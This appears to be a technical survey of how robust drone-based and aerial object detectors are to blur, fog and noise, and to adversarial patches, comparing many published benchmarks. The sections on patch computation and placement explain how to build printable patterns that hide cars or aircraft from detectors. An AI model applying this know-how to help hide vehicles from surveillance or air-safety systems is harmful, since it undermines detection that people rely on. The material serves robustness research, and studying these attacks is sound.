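Zoom blur was the most damaging corruption in both benchmarks, and it also shows how artificial the benchmarks can be. A drone descending at 5 metres per second from 40 metres enlarges the picture by about 0.2 per cent during a 1/60-second exposure. For the virtual camera described earlier, that smears a car at the edge of the frame by 1.3 pixels. Synthetic zoom blur usually averages several enlarged copies of the picture. If the largest copy is 10 per cent bigger, a car 300 pixels from the centre smears over 30 pixels, which may be more than its own length, while its label still marks its position in the sharp picture. He and colleagues degrade each image before cutting it into tiles, so the smear near the edge of a large image is even longer. A fast zoom lens might produce a similar smear, but ordinary flight would not.

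Synthetic motion blur is more realistic, but it is usually a single straight smear that leaves out the effect of camera rotation. UAV-C also applies its corruptions to every frame of a video, whereas a slowly vibrating camera blurs only some frames. Intermittent blur could make tracking easier, because the tracker can recover in the sharp frames, or harder, because the object's appearance keeps changing.

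Both benchmarks add noise to a finished picture, but in a camera noise arises at the sensor, and the camera then smooths and compresses the image. The noise that reaches a real detector is therefore softer than the pixel-by-pixel noise in the tests, so the very low scores probably overstate how much noise would harm detection from a drone flying in daylight.

A direct check would be to film the same road with a steady camera and a shaking one, blur the steady video by computer, and see whether a detector misses the same cars in both blurred videos. Neither benchmark includes such a comparison. Liu and colleagues mention BioDrone, a dataset filmed from a drone with flapping wings, so its strong camera shake is real. Researchers can use such footage to rank trackers under real shake, but they can't measure how much the shake reduced the trackers' accuracy because there is no steady recording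 of the same flight for comparison.

### Real footage sorted by altitude, view and weather

Labelled recordings of real flights avoid the problem of artificial blur. *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (Du, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents UAVDT, the best known of these for vehicles. It has about 80,000 frames, selected from more than ten hours of drone video over city streets, motorways and toll stations, with 840,000 boxes around some 2,700 vehicles. Labels give the altitude (10 to 30 metres, 30 to 70, or higher), the view (from the front, the side or above) and the conditions (daylight, night or fog).

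Four detectors of the time did poorly. The best, R-FCN, had an average precision of 34 per cent, compared with 70 per cent on the hard part of KITTI, a set of images taken from a car. The low scores are partly due to the required overlap (IoU) of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5, which is harder to meet with small boxes. But KITTI uses the same threshold for cars, so most of the gap must come from the images. Du, Qi and colleagues blame the small vehicles and cluttered backgrounds that come with height.

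All four detectors did better at low altitude and in side views, where vehicles show more detail. They also did better at night than in daylight, probably because the daylight videos contain more vehicles and busier backgrounds. The altitude result is similarly hard to interpret, because a high camera captures more traffic as well as showing each car smaller. Real footage contains genuine blur and weather, but conditions change together, so it cannot separate their effects as a corruption benchmark can.

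Detectors have improved greatly since then, at least on unaltered images. On VisDrone, Ye and Kyrkou list an average precision for cars of 51.7 per cent for Faster R-CNN, one of the four detectors in the UAVDT test, and 84.3 per cent for the best recent YOLO model. The older benchmark results therefore understate how well current detectors work on clear images. Newer detectors do not necessarily lose less accuracy on degraded images, however. A 2024 study by Munir and colleagues found that YOLOv5 was more robust to bad weather than later YOLO versions, although the later versions were much more accurate on clean VisDrone images.

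### Fog in ten steps

When drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours in 2018, fog and light rain made the cameras used to search for them less effective, according to reports that Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) cite in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. Their study measures how quickly a medium-sized YOLOv5 detector fails as fog thickens. It adds computer-generated fog at ten densities to drone videos filmed from the ground by a camera on a rotating mount.

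The fog follows a standard formula from atmospheric optics. If J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, its brightness in fog is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

A is the brightness of the fog, β is its density, d is the distance to the object, and t is the share of the original contrast that gets through. The videos contain no distance data, so Levy Birkental and colleagues replace d with a value that is largest at the centre of the picture and shrinks towards the corners. This value depends only on position and picture size, so a nearby drone in the centre gets more fog than a distant one at the edge.

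The table compares two versions of the detector, one trained only on clear images and one trained on equal numbers of clear and foggy images. The scores are for the stricter mAP. The second column applies the formula to frames 1,920 pixels wide, as in these videos.

| Fog density β | Contrast left at the centre | mAP, clear training | mAP, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.567 | 0.515 |
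| 0.05 | 11% | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 4.7% | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 1.9% | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.8% | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Training with fog helped at every density, and most in the middle of the range, where it raised the score from 0.088 to 0.408. It also lowered the score in clear air by 9.1 per cent. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, the clear-air score fell by only about 2 per cent, from 0.956 to 0.938, so much of the loss came from boxes fitting less tightly. For most users, the gain in fog would outweigh the loss in clear air. An earlier study of road vehicles by Mai and colleagues found a similar loss of about 8 per cent.

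The fog affected whether the detector found drones more than how accurately it located them. At a fog density of 0.07, the version trained on clear images found 38 per cent of the drones, down from 92 per cent in clear air, but the boxes it drew fitted about as well as before.

Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that most of the damage happens in light to moderate fog, and that a simple comparison of clear and foggy images would miss this. The second point is sound, but the first depends on what counts as light fog. Their thinnest fog already removes 89 per cent of the contrast at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones are. Their thickest leaves so little contrast there that a black drone would differ from a white sky by about half a brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and no detector could find it. They also say the score falls most steeply in the first step, from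 clear air to a fog density of 0.05, but that step is five times as wide as the later ones. For equal increases in density, the score falls fastest between 0.05 and 0.07.

The fog also removes more contrast from larger pictures, because the substitute distance grows with picture size. At a density of 0.14, a picture 500 pixels wide keeps 4.4 per cent of its contrast at the centre, about twenty times as much as these videos do. This may help to explain why Agarwal and colleagues, who devised this version of the fog, reported stable scores on ordinary photographs over the same ten densities. Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute the difference to the plain backgrounds behind drones, which is also plausible.

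Labels such as "heavy rain" are also hard to compare between studies. Rain reduced the success of the trackers in UAV-C by 3 per cent on average, but the heaviest rain in Munir and colleagues' tests lowered a YOLOv5 model's mAP from 95.6 to 47.9 per cent. Strong motion blur lowered the same model's mAP to 21.9 per cent. The HazyDet dataset contains downward-looking drone images with simulated haze and others taken in real haze, so researchers can check whether a method that works on one also works on the other.

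### Aircraft seen from other aircraft

A drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight has to detect other aircraft by itself, because many light aircraft and drones do not broadcast their position. The other aircraft is usually only a few pixels across, and both it and the camera are moving. In *Flying Objects Detection from a Single Moving Camera*, Rozantsev, Lepetit and Fua (2014) gave a detector four successive frames at once, hoping that motion would reveal objects too faint to see in one. Without correction for movement, average precision was 0.485 for drones and 0.497 for aircraft, worse than the best single-frame method's score of about 0.65. When they first shifted the frames to keep the target in the centre, the figures rose to 0.751 and 0.789.

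Amazon later released a far larger set of recordings for this task. The Registry of Open Data on AWS's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* page lists 4,943 flight sequences of about two minutes each, with more than 5.9 million images. Flying objects take up 0.01 per cent of the image on average, according to AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*. That is a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels in a frame of 2,448 by 2,048. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) reports that visibility was good in 69 per cent of the sequences, medium in 26 per cent and poor in 5 per cent, and that 80 per cent of the targets were above the horizon. A system could therefore do well on the set as a whole and still fail in haze or on targets seen against the ground.

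Rendered images can cover the rarer conditions evenly. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) used a flight simulator to make 72,000 images of three types of aircraft under six kinds of cloud cover in four parts of the United States. A YOLO detector trained on the full range scored an mAP of 0.979 on aircraft within 150 metres and 0.714 on those beyond 500 metres. It scored 0.983 on a Boeing 737 and 0.750 on a small Cessna.

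They then trained a second detector only on images from Palo Alto taken before three in the afternoon with little cloud. On all test images from Palo Alto it was nearly as good as the first, scoring 0.865 against 0.900. In Boston it scored 0.722 against 0.885, and in the late afternoon 0.657 against 0.846. The second detector had about a tenth as many training images, which probably accounts for some of the gap. But a shortage of images alone should have hurt it in Palo Alto too, so the narrow range of conditions was probably the main cause.

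Smyers and colleagues also connected both detectors to a simulated collision-avoidance system and ran 8,640 encounters, each of which would have ended in a near-collision if neither aircraft had turned away. Near-collisions still occurred in 14.3 per cent of encounters with the first detector and 16.5 per cent with the second, a fairly small difference in safety given the large difference in mAP. The Boeing, by far the easiest aircraft to detect, had a near-collision rate between those of the two smaller aircraft. These rates are probably too low, because the simulation gave the avoidance system the other aircraft's exact position as soon as the detector had found it.

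Small drones are even harder to detect. In *A2A-UAV*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) filmed 15 of them from another drone, by day and night. The typical target was 18 pixels square. The highest scores among the seven detectors tested were 0.286 on the stricter mAP and 0.685 at an overlap of 0.5. Much of this difference comes from the targets' small size, since shifting an 18-pixel box by 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically cuts the overlap to 0.53. In the example images, one detector gave the drones confidence scores of 0.91 to 1.00 by day and 0.76 to 0.98 at night, when they appeared mainly as spots of light.

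ASTM, a standards organisation, has published requirements for such systems on drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots. As Ghosh and colleagues summarise them, a system must have a better than 95 per cent chance of tracking an intruder at its claimed safe range, and must estimate the distance to within 15 per cent. The standard does not specify a type of sensor. Amazon's public challenge set a looser target. According to amazoncloud.cn, a tracker had to follow an aircraft for three seconds before the aircraft came within 300 metres.

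AirTrack, Ghosh and colleagues' system, lines up successive frames to remove the camera's movement, searches them at full resolution, and uses a second network to reject false alarms. They tested it on a Cessna among ordinary air traffic, and on a drone flying towards a helicopter. AirTrack met the 95 per cent requirement out to 700 metres. If a drone at 20 metres per second and a light aircraft at 60 metres per second are flying straight towards each other, that distance leaves just under nine seconds to get out of the way.

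## Vehicles: adversarial patterns added to recorded drone images

Most studies of hiding vehicles from drones only paste patches into recorded images, without printing them. These studies have the largest samples in the field, but their results depend heavily on the size of the patch and on how well the detector handles coverings of any kind.

### How a patch is computed

The usual method comes from work on hiding people. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to make a square about 40 centimetres wide that would hide whoever held it from the detector YOLOv2. They started with random colours and ran the detector on a set of photographs to find the people. They then pasted the square onto each person and ran the detector again to get new scores. Software can work backwards through the arithmetic from the scores to the colours, so they could adjust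 each pixel to lower the scores, as for any adversarial example. They repeated the process many times without changing the detector.

The detector supplies the boxes, so an attacker needs no hand-labelled images and can use footage of the place where the patch will go. For vehicles seen from above, the patch usually goes in the middle of the box, where the roof is. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) computes patches for aircraft.

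The search tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

L = S + αN + βV.

S is the detector's score for the covered objects, N penalises colours that a printer cannot produce, and V penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights α and β set how much the penalties count.

Thys and colleagues tried three versions of S and measured how many of the people found in the original photographs the detector still found. With a patch computed to lower the objectness score, the detector still found 26 per cent. With one computed to lower only the score for "person", it found 78 per cent, not much lower than the 87 per cent it found with a square of random noise. With patches computed to lower the product of the two scores, it found 39 per cent. One of these patches came to look like a teddy bear, which was another of the detector's classes, and this resemblance would be of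 little use against a detector not trained to recognise teddy bears.

N is the sum of each pixel's distance from the nearest colour in a list of printable colours. Without this penalty, the search could produce vivid screen colours that no ink can reproduce. The list is suitable only for the printer and paper used to make it. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* instead takes candidate colours from the drone images and keeps those that a standard printing process can mix, which also makes the patch less conspicuous.

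V adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels running dark, light, dark, light has three changes, while the same pixels arranged dark, dark, light, light have only one. A blur of two pixels turns the first row grey but leaves the second with a dark end and a light end. The penalty therefore favours patterns that can remain visible after a camera blurs them.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied this penalty for strips pasted on the ground around cars. With no penalty, the strips lowered the cars' objectness scores by 33 per cent on average. A light penalty increased the reduction to about 80 per cent. The heaviest penalty produced strips of almost uniform colour and a reduction of 47 per cent. The gain from light smoothing probably comes from the resizing step. Woo and Lee shrink every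 image to 256 by 256 pixels before detection, which averages away fine detail, so optimising that detail achieves little. Easier printing cannot explain the gain, because they printed nothing in this test.

A pattern computed for one view tends to fail in others, so the search also varies the view. At each step, the software rotates the patch by a random angle, changes its size, brightness and contrast, and adds noise. It then adjusts the patch to lower the average score over all these versions and many photographs. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, something else incorrect 16 times and a turtle twice.

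However, a roof pattern that works well on average over the simulated views may still fail from one particular height. Athalye and colleagues also point out that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the range of views chosen for it. When they computed the turtle's pattern, the farthest simulated camera was only a fifth farther away than the nearest, whereas a drone that climbs from 50 to 90 metres increases its distance by four-fifths. The attacker can widen the range, but a wider range generally requires bigger changes to the object, and if it is wide enough no pattern will work. Adding other kinds of variation does not always help either; simulated weather did not make the patches of Du and colleagues more effective.

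### Patches on VisDrone images

Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, applied the method to the drone images of VisDrone. They attacked two versions of the detector YOLOv5, a small one with 7.2 million parameters and a large one with 46.5 million. They trained each version once from scratch and once starting from a model already trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. To make the patch work even if a printer got its colours slightly wrong, they shifted the colours at random during the computation instead of penalising unprintable ones.

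They removed all objects that filled less than 0.05 per cent of the image, so that every remaining object had room for a patch. In a frame of 640 by 640 pixels, that threshold is a box about 14 pixels square, and a patch covering 30 per cent of it is about 8 pixels wide. The test therefore leaves out the most distant vehicles, which are hard to detect and to attack.

Enlarging the patch from 20 to 30 per cent of the box raised the attack success rate on cars from 41 to 78 per cent against the small COCO-trained model. The abstract gives the highest white-box rate as 80 per cent.

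They then tried the car patch on the other three models without changing it:

| Model under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Small, COCO start (used to compute the patch) | 78.1% |
| Small, trained from scratch | 75.7% |
| Large, COCO start | 79.0% |
| Large, trained from scratch | 69.0% |

Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas treat these differences between the small and large models as no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. They conclude that an attacker needs to know only the type of detector on the drone. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because all four models belong to one family and were trained on the same drone images. An attacker would seldom have the defender's training images, and the defender might use a different family. The team left transfer between families for later work.

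Patches of random noise served as a control. Averaged over all classes and models, noise lowered mAP by 37 per cent and the computed patches lowered it by 80 per cent, but the effect of noise varied between vehicles. With the small COCO-trained model, average precision for cars fell from 0.87 to 0.70 under noise and to 0.27 under the computed patch, so most of the loss was due to the computed pattern. For trucks it fell from 0.46 to 0.14 under noise and to 0.03 under the computed patch, so random noise was enough to cause about three-quarters of the loss.

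### EVD4UAV: the same attacks from three heights

VisDrone does not sort its images by height, so Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) filmed traffic in California and Ohio at 50, 70 and 90 metres for *EVD4UAV*. They used a small DJI drone with its camera pointing almost straight down. Their dataset has 6,284 images and 90,886 labelled vehicles, more than half of them in the images from 90 metres. Most of the images were taken in cloudy weather, about a fifth in sunshine and about a tenth at dusk.

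Three detectors of different designs were trained on half of the images and tested on the other half, with all vehicles treated as one class. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. YOLOv8 predicts its boxes in a single pass. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part. Without patches, all three had an mAP above 0.91 at every height. The task was fairly easy, with a single class, an overhead view, and test images from the same drone as the training images.

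Sun and colleagues computed one white-box patch against each detector. They also tried two attacks that never used the detectors. For the first, they adjusted a patch until CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified the covered vehicles as boats. For the second, they made an ordinary image classifier's internal representations of covered and uncovered vehicles as different as possible.

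The patch had to cover less than 40 per cent of the average vehicle's area at each height. It was 50 pixels wide in images from 50 metres, 40 pixels from 70 metres and 30 pixels from 90 metres. These sizes roughly match a single real patch seen from each height, as the 70-metre and 90-metre versions would be only 12 and 8 per cent wider on the ground than the 50-metre one. It would be a big patch, though, because a square covering 40 per cent of a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres is as wide as the car.

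The table gives mAP in per cent at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The three numbers in each cell are for 50, 70 and 90 metres, and lower numbers mean a more effective attack.

| On the vehicles | Faster R-CNN | DETR | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 / 95 / 96 | 95 / 93 / 91 | 98 / 99 / 99 |
| Plain cover | 91 / 91 / 90 | 94 / 92 / 91 | 97 / 98 / 99 |
| Random noise | 93 / 94 / 94 | 94 / 92 / 90 | 95 / 96 / 98 |
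| Patch computed against Faster R-CNN | 17 / 29 / 51 | 89 / 85 / 87 | 96 / 94 / 98 |
| Patch computed against DETR | 74 / 86 / 86 | 51 / 74 / 87 | 92 / 88 / 97 |
| Patch computed against YOLOv8 | 51 / 68 / 92 | 31 / 54 / 86 | 34 / 10 / 75 |
| "Boat" patch from CLIP | 93 / 91 / 92 | 91 / 81 / 88 | 94 / 83 / 97 |
| Patch from classifier features | 93 / 95 / 95 | 91 / 93 / 90 | 95 / 96 / 98 |

Each white-box patch was least effective from 90 metres against the detector it was computed for. From that height, DETR scored 87 per cent with its own patch and 90 per cent with random noise, so the patch had very little effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that none of their attacks works reliably across the three heights. The two attacks made without a detector were weak overall, and the CLIP patch had a clear effect only from 70 metres, and only on DETR and YOLOv8.

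The patches also transferred unevenly between detectors. The patch computed against Faster R-CNN affected YOLOv8 about as much as random noise did, but the patch computed against YOLOv8 lowered DETR's score more than the one computed against DETR itself, at all three heights. Full access to a model evidently does not guarantee the strongest attack on it, because the search for a patch can produce a weak one. Sun and colleagues used a different measure of success for each detector, and the one for DETR may have been harder to optimise.

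Attacks should weaken as the drone climbs because detail is lost with height, but this does not explain why the YOLOv8 patch worked best from 70 metres. Sun and colleagues also shrank the patch and tested it again, which gives several combinations of patch width and height that help to separate the possible causes. The table shows YOLOv8's mAP in per cent.

| Patch width in the image | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
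|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 34 | | |
| 40 pixels | 35 | 10 | |
| 30 pixels | 84 | 40 | 75 |
| 20 pixels | | 99 | 99 |
| 10 pixels | | | 98 |

A patch with the same number of pixels was more effective at 70 metres than at 50, presumably because it covered a larger share of each vehicle. At 90 metres, a 30-pixel patch covered an even larger share but was much less effective than at 70. So neither the number of pixels nor the share of the vehicle covered is enough to predict the result. The size of the cars in the image probably matters too, since a detector may rely on different features for cars that appear small than for cars that appear large.

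Smaller patches also transferred much less effectively to other detectors. At 50 metres, shrinking the patch from 50 to 40 pixels barely changed YOLOv8's score, but DETR's recovered from 31 to 93 per cent and Faster R-CNN's from 51 to 85. Sun and colleagues resized a finished patch instead of computing a new one for each size, so a patch designed to be small might do better than these figures suggest.

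### How much any covering hides

Plain covers and random noise hardly affected the detectors in EVD4UAV, but in other studies they caused most of the drop in detection scores. Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, retested the 2023 patch on DroneVehicle, another set of drone images, using four versions of YOLOv5. With each detector's score on clean images set to 100 per cent, random patches alone lowered the scores to between 11 and 26 per cent, and the 2023 patch lowered them to between 4 and 12 per cent.

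The table compares the studies. Its last column gives the loss from random noise as a share of the loss from the computed patch.

| Study and test | mAP, no patch | mAP, random noise | mAP, computed patch | Share of loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, YOLOv8 at 50 m | 98% | 95% | 34% | 5% |
| Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, cars | 87% | 70% | 27% | 28% |
| Woo and Lee, roof patches | 56% | 20% | 6% | 72% |
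| Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, trucks | 46% | 14% | 3% | 74% |
| Kong and colleagues, large YOLOv5 | 100% (rescaled) | 11% | 7% | 95% |

The spread is probably due mainly to how closely each detector's training images resembled its test images. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on images from the same drone, whereas Kong and colleagues used detectors trained on other collections. A detector may barely recognise cars in images unlike those it was trained on, so that any large square on the roof is enough to make it miss them. Kong and colleagues also used the stricter version of mAP, which penalises loosely fitting boxes.

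An attack success rate of 80 per cent could therefore result from an effective pattern or a fragile detector, and only a size-matched control can distinguish them. The choice of control also matters. In EVD4UAV, a plain cover harmed Faster R-CNN more than noise did, but the reverse was true for YOLOv8. In Woo and Lee's test, heavily smoothed strips, which were almost one colour, lowered objectness scores by 47 per cent, while strips of random noise lowered them by 21 per cent. A well-chosen plain colour may thus be a stronger attack than noise, so a study that uses only noise as its control could attribute an effect of the pattern's colour to the pattern itself.

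Kong and colleagues were mainly interested in patches that people would not notice. When they toned down the 2023 patch to match its surroundings, the score of the large YOLOv5 rose from 6.5 to 11.0 per cent, barely below the 11.4 per cent for random noise. Restricting the colours from the start worked better. They used an image generator limited to the colours of sand to compute a patch that lowered the same detector's score to 5.5 per cent, which is less than with the original 2023 patch.

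### Patches designed to survive motion blur

*Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* adds artificial motion blur, whereas the tests above used images about as sharp as the drone had recorded them. The target is again YOLOv5 on VisDrone images, and the patch is meant to hide cars, trucks, vans and buses. While computing the patch, the software blurs it in random directions, because an attacker cannot know which way the drone will fly. A penalty also discourages fine detail, which blur would remove anyway.

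The main test used 200 images in which the detector had found every vehicle before a patch was added. The success rates below are for one synthetic blur, with a length of 5 and an angle of 30 degrees.

| Patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.5% |
| With blur in the computation | 58.3% |
| With the penalty on fine detail | 59.8% |
| With both | 64.7% |

Either measure alone gave most of the improvement. With slight blur (length 1), the ordinary patch and the full version were about equally effective, at 87.6 and 87.9 per cent. At length 8, their effectiveness fell to 42.3 and 61.8 per cent respectively. This fits what optics predicts, since blur removes fine detail more than broad shapes. The lowest fifth of the frequency range, which represents the broadest shapes, held 77 per cent of the pattern's energy in the full version and 52 per cent in the ordinary patch.

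These rates are much harder to interpret for a real flight, because the paper does not state whether the blur length is in image pixels or patch pixels. Five image pixels would be realistic for a fast, low drone in poor light, close to the 4.4 pixels calculated earlier for the virtual camera. Five patch pixels could be almost no blur, because if a patch 300 pixels wide shrinks to 20 pixels when the software pastes it on a car, a 5-pixel blur shrinks to a third of a pixel.

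The paper also does not state whether the blur covered the vehicles as well as the patches, and it gives no detection rate for blurred vehicles without patches. The blur may therefore account for some of the successes. At length 8 the detector still found 57.7 per cent of the vehicles with ordinary patches, so blur alone is unlikely to have hidden more than about 42 per cent. At least 19 of the full version's 61.8 percentage points would then be due to its pattern.

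Covering the vehicles accounts for another part of the effect. In sharp images, the full version made the detector miss 94 per cent of vans and 90 per cent of buses. The paper's reported increases over a random patch imply that a random patch alone made it miss about half of each. The detector had found all of these vehicles when nothing covered them.

The full version also worked on other YOLO models, including YOLOv3 and three sizes of YOLOv5. Over the whole VisDrone test set, it succeeded against 84 to 89 per cent of objects without blur, and 66 to 72 per cent with a blur of length 3. These results again show transfer within one model family. The study reports no tests with printed patches or in flight.

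### From a pasted patch to a real roof

Pasting a patch into a recorded image gives the attacker advantages that placing one on a real roof would not. The software centres the patch on every vehicle. Thys and colleagues found that when their patch failed to hide someone, it was usually off-centre. The software also keeps the patch flat and complete, even where a real one would have to bend over a windscreen or stick out past the doors. It changes the patch's brightness at random, regardless of whether the car is in shadow.

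A less obvious problem is that the 2023 study and Kong and colleagues both rotate the patch by at most 20 degrees either way. VisDrone's boxes are upright rectangles that do not record which way a vehicle faces, so a pasted patch stays nearly upright in the image even when the car beneath it faces sideways. A printed patch would turn with the car, so a drone approaching from another side would film the pattern at an angle the computation never included.

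Printing can change which design works best. In digital tests, Du and colleagues hid cars most effectively with strips on the ground around them, but after printing, a patch on the roof worked better. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips must be in an exact position relative to the car, which is possible in software but not when people lay out printed strips.

A digital success rate is therefore best read as an upper bound for the pattern and detector tested, in the kind of images the experimenters assumed. It does not estimate how often the pattern would work in the field. A more skilled attacker could also exceed it, as DETR's greater weakness to a patch computed against YOLOv8 shows.

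## Aircraft: tests on overhead images and scale models

A parked aircraft is a larger and more distinctive target than a car. At 30 centimetres per pixel, typical of a sharp satellite image, the bounding box around an airliner 36 metres across contains about 14,000 pixels, while the box around a car contains about 90. From above, the wings and fuselage form a cross that few other objects resemble. Anyone who wants to hide the aircraft can put a pattern on the wings, which are large enough to hold one, or on the bare ground around them, which takes up much of the bounding box.

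Aircraft also differ in size far more than cars do. A light Cessna has a wingspan of about 11 metres and a Tu-95 bomber about 50. According to earlier work cited by Shrestha and colleagues, a patch small enough not to cover a small aircraft is too small to affect a large one. The usual answer is to scale the patch to the aircraft. A patch a tenth as wide as the box would be 1.1 metres wide on the Cessna and 5 metres on the bomber. In the same satellite picture, these widths would be about 4 and 17 pixels, and a 4-by-4-pixel square can hold very little pattern. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* instead computes a single patch to work over a continuous range of sizes.

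In the experiments below, researchers pasted patterns into recorded overhead images, or printed them and photographed scale models. None of the experiments involved a real aircraft with a pattern on it.

### Patch size and position on one detector

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) examines patches as an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to spread over something as large as a plane. The paper assumes that a detector searches drone footage first and that a human analyst sees only what the detector reports. The analyst would notice a garish patch on a wing at once, but has no reason to look at the image if the detector reports nothing in it.

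They attacked YOLOv2's detection of planes in DOTA, the collection of aerial images that He and colleagues degraded in their corruption tests. They computed the patches on 2,200 image tiles containing planes and tested them on 850 others. They counted only the planes that YOLOv2 found in the clean tiles, so average precision without a patch is 100 per cent by definition. They rotated the patch through all angles while computing it because planes in overhead images point in every direction, and most of the resulting patterns are roughly circular. The effect of such a pattern should depend less on the drone's direction of approach than that of the vehicle patches that were rotated by at most 20 degrees.

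The table gives average precision for three of their five arrangements, with random noise of the same size as the control.

| Patch | Width relative to the box | Random noise | Computed patch | Share of loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% | 51% |
| Small, on the plane | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% | 10% |
| Large, beside the plane | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% | 6% |

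The large patch hid the most planes, but about half of its effect came from covering part of the plane. Moving it off the plane removed most of its effect. The small patch covers only 1 per cent of the box's area, and nearly all of its effect came from its pattern. A pair of patches with about the same combined area as the small one worked no better, and a less colourful version worked much less well.

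Adhikari and colleagues also shrank the large patch to the small size. The shrunken patch lowered average precision by 23.6 points more than noise did, compared with 56 points for the pattern computed at that size. Shrinking only the patch differs from flying higher, which also makes the plane smaller in the image. They did not vary the camera's height, so the only distance they tested was between the patch and the plane.

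They did not print their patches, but they expected printed versions to work about as well because other printed patches had hidden people from detectors. However, printing made two of Lu and colleagues' stop signs much less effective.

### On the aircraft or beside it

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* extends the comparison to ten detectors, all trained on DOTA. Its patches come from a different image collection, RSOD, so, unlike in the VisDrone tests, the attacker does not need the defender's training images. Its method lowers the average score of all the aircraft in an image, whereas earlier methods lowered only the highest score.

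The same group then tried a larger pattern that surrounds the aircraft without covering it. In *CBA* ("contextual background attack"), Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) photographed a model aircraft, cut out its outline by computer and optimised only the pixels outside it. In their digital tests, they pasted the pattern beside the aircraft instead, because the outline did not fit other types of aircraft.

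The table combines the two studies and gives average precision in per cent, with detections in the clean images again counted as 100. Each pattern was computed against the detector in its row. YOLOv5 comes in five sizes, from n (smallest) to x (largest).

| Detector | Noise on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft | Background pattern, beside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94 | 6 | 21 | 63 |
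| YOLOv3 | 95 | 59 | 65 | 75 |
| YOLOv5n | 95 | 84 | 39 | 51 |
| YOLOv5s | 95 | 64 | 61 | 69 |
| YOLOv5m | 96 | 74 | 55 | 68 |
| YOLOv5l | 97 | 72 | 54 | 73 |
| YOLOv5x | 97 | 74 | 63 | 68 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81 | 33 | 30 | 29 |
| SSD | 76 | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Swin Transformer | 89 | 74 | 58 | 60 |

The benchmark's abstract reports a drop in average precision of up to 87.86 per cent. That figure is for YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO model in the table, and is the difference between its average precision with noise (94.19) and with the patch (6.33). By the same calculation, the patch on the aircraft lowered average precision by only 11 points for YOLOv5n and 15 for the Swin detector.

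YOLOv2 was also vulnerable to patches computed against other models. The patch for YOLOv5s lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 9 per cent, while the patch for YOLOv2 left YOLOv5s at 73 per cent. According to the benchmark, how well a patch transfers depends closely on how robust the attacked model is. Adhikari and colleagues tested only YOLOv2, so their results probably overstate how well the same patches would hide planes from later detectors.

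For seven of the ten detectors, the patch beside the aircraft impaired detection more than the patch on it, the opposite of what Adhikari and colleagues found. One likely reason is that detectors use the surroundings as well as the aircraft, and later models may do so more than YOLOv2. The benchmark has no noise control for patches on the ground because they don't cover the aircraft. But an unoptimised object on the ground can also affect a detector, as the noise strips beside cars did in Woo and Lee's tests. Some of the effect in the fourth column may therefore not come from the patch's pattern.

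In these digital tests, the background pattern was less effective than the benchmark's ordinary patch in the same place against eight of the ten detectors.

### Printed patterns and model aircraft

Both studies then moved to printed patterns. In the benchmark, the researchers photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in a recorded aerial image. The patterns therefore passed through a printer and a camera, but not the camera that recorded the aircraft. The researchers also photographed model aircraft carrying patches, from several angles and distances. The results are example pictures in which the patches hide most of the model aircraft, with no count for calculating a success rate.

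Lian and colleagues put 18 model aircraft, at a scale of 1:400, on or beside patterns printed on an office laser printer, and ran 20 detectors on the photographs. They measured each detector's average confidence over the 18 models, counting anything below 0.2 as zero. The table shows results for six of the detectors, again with each pattern computed against the detector in that row.

| Detector | No pattern | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft | Pattern around aircraft |
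|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| SSD | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Swin Transformer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

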